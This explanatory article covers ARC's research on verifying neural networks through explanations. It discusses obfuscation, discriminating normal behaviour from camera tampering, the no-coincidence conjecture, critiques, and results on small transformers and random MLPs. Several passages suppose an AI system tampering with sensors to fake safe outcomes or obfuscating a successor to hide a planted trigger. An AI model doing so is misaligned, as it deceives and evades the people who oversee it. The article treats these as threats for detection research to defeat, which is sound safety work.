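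Gradient descent may not remain the only source of these programs. A capable AI system that writes software or designs its own successor could choose a secret and run an obfuscator, as a person can. The argument that trained networks are not deliberately obfuscated would not apply if the system had a reason to hide something. This is not an immediate worry, because today's obfuscators are far too slow. Developers could also insist on seeing the source code and the random bits the obfuscator used.

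### Explanation and discrimination

ARC wants to verify networks using explanations. It counts an account of why a model shows some behaviour as an explanation if a computer can use or check it, even if no person can read it. This aim is less ambitious than human understanding because the explanation may be as large as the network, but more ambitious because it has to cover the whole network.

Christiano set out the underlying conjectures in 2022, in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* His example is a model that predicts what a camera will show. It often predicts a smiling human face. Usually this is because it expects a person to be standing there, but it would make the same prediction if it expected someone to tamper with the camera. Anyone who uses the model to choose actions needs to tell these cases apart. Christiano's two conjectures are:

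- **Explanation.** People can efficiently find explanations specific enough to distinguish actions that keep humans safe from actions that only make the cameras show safe humans.
- **Discrimination.** People can efficiently find a program, called a discriminator, that sorts the two kinds of action.

If the conjecture about discrimination is false, the problem is worse than a lack of explanations. A developer could not train a model to report tampering, even with perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations, because there would be no efficient way to recognise tampering.

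### Learning the explanation with the model

Christiano's argument that explanations can be found efficiently starts by assuming that they are no larger than the models they explain. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If developers had found it by trying weights at random, then finding an explanation of some behaviour with at most that many parameters in the same way would take no longer. For local search, which makes small random changes and keeps those that help, the assumption must hold at each step, so whenever a small change improves the model, a change no larger must be enough to update the explanation. Christiano thinks that gradient descent would probably work too if local search does, though it is harder to analyse.

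But an explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead, where each cell's next state depends only on its own state and the number of its live neighbours. About 200 bits are enough to write down the rules. But two distant parts of the grid might show related activity because a pattern of 250 cells travels between them, and describing that pattern could take more bits than describing the rules.

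A different search, which simulates random cells, can find such patterns. Gliders, small patterns that move diagonally across the grid, can cause a strong correlation only if they arise often from random starting positions. If they do, the search will come across them about as quickly as the model produces them, using no more computation than the model does. Christiano therefore considers it plausible that finding an explanation never takes more computation than finding and running the model. In 2022 he knew of no strong argument that either conjecture holds in the worst case, and of no compelling counterexample.

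### The test for prime numbers

The hardest case for discrimination that Christiano had found comes from number theory, and he describes it in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime:

1. Pick a random whole number a below n.
2. Compute the remainder when n divides aⁿ. Repeated squaring makes this fast even for huge n.
3. Pass n if the remainder equals a.

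Every prime passes the test because it is prime. Most other numbers soon fail, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561, all divide 560.

In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to the camera showing a smiling face. Prime numbers correspond to cases where a real person is there, and Carmichael numbers correspond to cases of tampering. If someone searches for a number that passes the test and also has another property, and that property is rare among primes, they could end up with a Carmichael number. A planner that searches for actions with good-looking results could end up tampering in the same way.

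Mathematicians do have a discriminator, the Rabin–Miller test. If n is an odd prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave the remainder 1 when divided by n. The test looks for another such number, which would prove that n is not prime. For 561, it can use 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves the remainder 67 when divided by 561. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 561 is not prime.

Christiano's worry is therefore about finding discriminators, since this example is not a counterexample to their existence. People knew the Fermat test long before they found a fast test without false positives in the 1970s, and no obvious automatic procedure turns the first into the second. Training might similarly produce a model that predicts camera images very well without producing any way to recognise tampering. Christiano estimated a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms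 are always distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

### What obfuscation threatens

Suppose a circuit outputs 1 if either of two unrelated conditions, A or B, holds, and somebody obfuscates it. Given only the obfuscated circuit, it may be infeasible to work out which condition caused a particular output. But a fast discriminator exists, namely the original code for A and B. It is also shorter than the obfuscated circuit, which has to contain whatever the obfuscator added.

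Obfuscation therefore casts doubt on the claim that anyone can find an explanation by studying a finished program. A short explanation may still exist, and an observer might have been able to write it down while the programmer was at work. Christiano had already proposed in 2022 to build the explanation alongside the model, and a more recent overview of ARC's research gives obfuscation as a reason for doing so. Analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if somebody had obfuscated them. ARC hopes to monitor training so that it can note each new structure as it appears in the weights and add it to the explanation.

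ARC's *Competing with sampling* states the hope more exactly. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that takes about as long to run, receives the same random numbers, and produces an explanation not much larger than the network. This covers malicious training, because if the training algorithm uses its random numbers to choose a secret seed and plant a trigger, the explaining algorithm can compute the same seed and include it in the explanation. But the explaining algorithm may be different for each training algorithm, so the claim could be true without developers knowing how to write the one they need.

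The explanations are also heuristic arguments rather than proofs. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC argues that proofs will not scale to large networks, because a proof must bound every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways irrelevant to the network's behaviour. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out.

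This works well for C_y when y is random. Treating the generator's outputs as random strings gives a chance of at most 1 in 2¹²⁸ that the circuit ever outputs 1, which is the right conclusion even without a proof. But if someone computed y from a secret seed, the same reasoning gives the same estimate, which is now wrong and stays wrong until someone points out the seed. So heuristic explanations may remove the need to prove a lack of structure, but they don't protect against structure that nobody has found, which is why ARC needs access to training.

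ARC measures an explanation's quality by how many bits of surprise it removes. One of its examples is a circuit with eight inputs that looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, this amounts to 256 bits of surprise, one for each combination. The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, and the last gate outputs TRUE if either half does. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. A computer can calculate this score, so it could in principle use gradient descent to search for better explanations.

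### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

All this assumes that explanations exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed, as a general principle, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, he would expect someone to be able to explain why. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, turned this principle into a precise conjecture about circuits.

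The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so anyone can recover the input from the output. We call a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits zero-avoiding if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

A random circuit is extremely unlikely to be zero-avoiding. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all possible strings, each of these inputs has about a one in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. About 2ⁿ of them should do so, and the chance that none does is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, that is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. But zero-avoiding circuits are easy to design. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones.

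Neyman conjectures that there is an efficient verifier V that takes a reversible circuit and an additional string, called advice, and meets two conditions:

1. For every zero-avoiding circuit, there is some advice, of a length polynomial in the circuit's size, that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

A random circuit here has n² layers of n gates each. The gates are randomly wired, and each is chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible gates with three inputs and three outputs.

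Neyman and his colleagues first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. They dropped this version partly because a verifier could do without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if every output was 1. It is harder to replace advice with testing for zero-avoiding circuits, because even a random circuit gives an output ending in n zeros on only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs.

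The conjecture requires much less than an explanation of every program. Most circuits need no explanation, because they do nothing surprising. For the surprising ones, the advice has to exist, but nobody has to be able to find it. V may also make mistakes, because the figure in the second condition is 99%. If it were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. NP = coNP would mean that every true claim of the form "this circuit never outputs 1" had a short proof.

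Because V is allowed some mistakes, it is not sound in the sense that matters for safety. By a simple estimate, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the rest has a 37% chance of being zero-avoiding. V must accept every zero-avoiding circuit of this kind, and Neyman expects that it will have to do so on advice that only points out the untouched bits. But then V would also accept the other 63%. A similar verifier for AI systems could show that good behaviour was plausible, given the structure in the advice, but not that it was certain.

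Obfuscation alone does not refute the conjecture. The advice for an obfuscated circuit could be the original circuit, its advice, and the obfuscator's random bits, so that V could repeat the obfuscation and check that the results match. However, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose using the same sort of circuit, reversible circuits, to build an obfuscator for all circuits. Their method makes small random changes to reversible circuits and relies on a new assumption about how random such circuits look. If it works, it will provide a way to disguise the structure that V needs, and V will depend even more on the right advice.

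A follow-up post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that under a further assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Neyman thinks the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit is zero-avoiding purely by chance. If the conjecture were refuted, ARC might lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

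### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on these questions at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed that the plan would work. He finds the no-coincidence principle at least somewhat plausible but doubts that anyone can create a formal language for heuristic arguments. The possible counterexample to the principle that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture. According to the conjecture, for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

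Matolcsi's main objection concerns facts that a model has learned from its data. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American history and not in the network, so anyone explaining the network has to accept the connection as a brute fact. But if "the model behaves nicely when someone asks it to" also counts as a brute fact, the explanation is useless for detecting deception. He saw no principled way to decide which facts can be treated as brute facts.

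The search for an explanation could also pursue irrelevant facts. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the theory of gravity that connects them. A search that rewards simpler explanations might then try to derive that theory and run out of computing time before it reached anything relevant to deception. Tool use causes a similar problem. An explanation of why a model succeeds when it can run code or search the web must include facts about the interpreter and the internet that are not in the model's weights.

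Matolcsi also points to a practical weakness in the plan to watch training. A company may have trained its base model years ago and may only be adjusting it now. The record of how the important structures arose would then be incomplete, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

ARC's replies in 2026 narrow the problem. Its researchers no longer treat any fact about a pure computation as brute. For example, they now expect to be able to calculate how much less often a chess-playing network wins against a given opponent after losing its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing a sample of games. They need brute facts only for data from the outside world, where a simplicity rule should decide which facts count as brute. "Obama follows Barack" takes very little to express, but "This model always behaves nicely" takes about as much as the model itself,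 so a search for simple facts would look for something underneath it. The researchers also now hope to find a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that helps to answer any typical question about it, instead of dividing a limited effort among separate questions.

These replies remove some of the vagueness that Matolcsi complained about, but they involve a bolder claim. One ARC researcher conceded to him that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the problem of facts learned from data. Matolcsi puts the chance that the ambitious plan works at about 0%. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives about a 10% chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI systems take over the research. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding the explanations is not much harder than finding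 the phenomena.

### Compact proofs for a small transformer

Some evidence comes from networks small enough to study completely. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and each started from a different random point. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and checked their method on 604 more models that handled lists of other lengths.

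Each strategy consists of a program that calculates a lower limit on a model's accuracy from its weights, and a proof that the limit is valid for any model of this type. The researchers found that the models use a simple method. A model's attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of one in the number, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the model copies it to the output. The better a strategy uses this knowledge, the fewer inputs it has to consider.

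| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the model's main pathways separately ("cubic") | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use most of the explanation of how it works ("sub-cubic") | 2²¹ | about 70% |

The cubic strategy takes about one four-millionth of the compute needed to run every input, and it loses less than five percentage points. With 50,000 possible tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, it would take around 10²⁰ steps according to its compute formula, while running every input would mean trying about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of them. The formula holds only for this task and this one-layer design, but the result shows that training can produce a network with a shortcut and that people can find it.

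In the last row of the table, the models are just as accurate as before, but the proof that takes less computation guarantees only 70% accuracy, and some other strategies that save computation guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues attribute this to what they call structureless errors, small parts of the computation that look like noise. In practice these parts mostly cancel out or do not matter. For example, removing the effect of a number's position on attention changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%. But a proof has to allow for the worst way the unexplained parts could combine, and as the number of parts grows, so does this allowance, until the guarantee is worthless.

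The models' main mechanism was easy to find, so this difficulty is not obfuscation. It resembles the circuit C_y with a random y, which hides nothing, although nobody can prove that. For one of the same models, ARC wrote a heuristic explanation that estimates the errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the results come much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do.

### Estimating what random networks do

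ARC now measures its progress against sampling, which means running a model on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling works for any model but is very poor at detecting rare failures. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent events coincide, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of one in 10¹⁸, and detecting it by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood this structure could estimate each of the three probabilities from about a million runs and multiply them.

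Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, report the most developed result. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of plain layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to every number. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular MLP, given its weights, over random inputs that follow a bell curve. Their method never runs an input through the network:

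1. Describe the inputs by their averages, by how strongly each pair of numbers varies together, and, if more accuracy is needed, by similar statistics for larger groups. These statistics are called cumulants.
2. Calculate approximately what each layer does to the cumulants.
3. At the last layer, report the calculated average of the output.

For networks with n units in each layer, Wu and colleagues prove that the method can match the accuracy of sampling in about 1/n of the time. The proof applies to networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers, very large n, and polynomial activation functions. It also requires high accuracy, with a mean squared error of at most about 1/n². They tested the method on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each and about 330,000 weights. It beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor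 of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

The result counts against the idea that the only way to learn what a network does is to run it. But random weights contain no learned structure for an explanation to describe. The guarantee is also an average over random networks, so a particular network could be an exception. Trained networks are exceptions almost by definition, since training selects weights that behave unlike random ones.

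Progress on trained networks is more limited. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC described partial progress on two-layer networks in which gradient descent trains only the second layer. The method for random networks is not expected to work on these, because it ignores the statistics of large groups of units, which may be the ones that matter in a trained network. ARC had not solved the case of random recurrent networks either. These apply the same weights repeatedly and can carry out any algorithm, so complicated structure can arise in them by chance. According to the later overview, ARC did not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find structure in a computation and use it to improve an estimate. Its author writes that continued failure to produce simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

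The largest models have trillions of parameters, more than 100 million times as many as the transformers in the work on compact proofs, and about three million times as many as the MLPs. Their inputs and goals are also harder to define. "The largest of four numbers" and a bell curve both have exact definitions, but nobody can write down the distribution of requests that people will send to a language model, or define exactly which answers would be harmful.

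### How to tell whether training obfuscates

Current methods fail to explain large networks, but this is weak evidence that training produces obfuscated computation, because the same methods still struggle with small networks that nobody suspects of being obfuscated. A proof would be much stronger evidence. It would have to show that anyone who could efficiently explain the networks produced by some ordinary training procedure could also break a cryptographic assumption. Proofs about obfuscated circuits have this form, but they already cover programs that somebody makes hard to read, so a proof about an artificial training procedure that plants secrets would not be enough.

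Researchers could test Christiano's conjecture about discrimination by looking for a trained network that reaches the same output by two clearly different mechanisms, with no known efficient way to tell which one produced it. In 2022, Christiano knew of no function, trained or designed, with this property. An example from ordinary training would seriously undermine ARC's plan, though someone might later find an efficient way to tell the mechanisms apart, as mathematicians did for Carmichael numbers.

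Another experiment would compare two groups of analysts, one with only the finished weights and the other with the full training record as well. If both groups could predict the network's rare failures, ordinary training would not be obfuscating much. If only the group with the record could, training would be obscuring structure from anyone who had only the weights, and outside inspectors would need access to the training process too. If neither could, the result would be harder to interpret, because it might only mean that nobody had found the right method yet.
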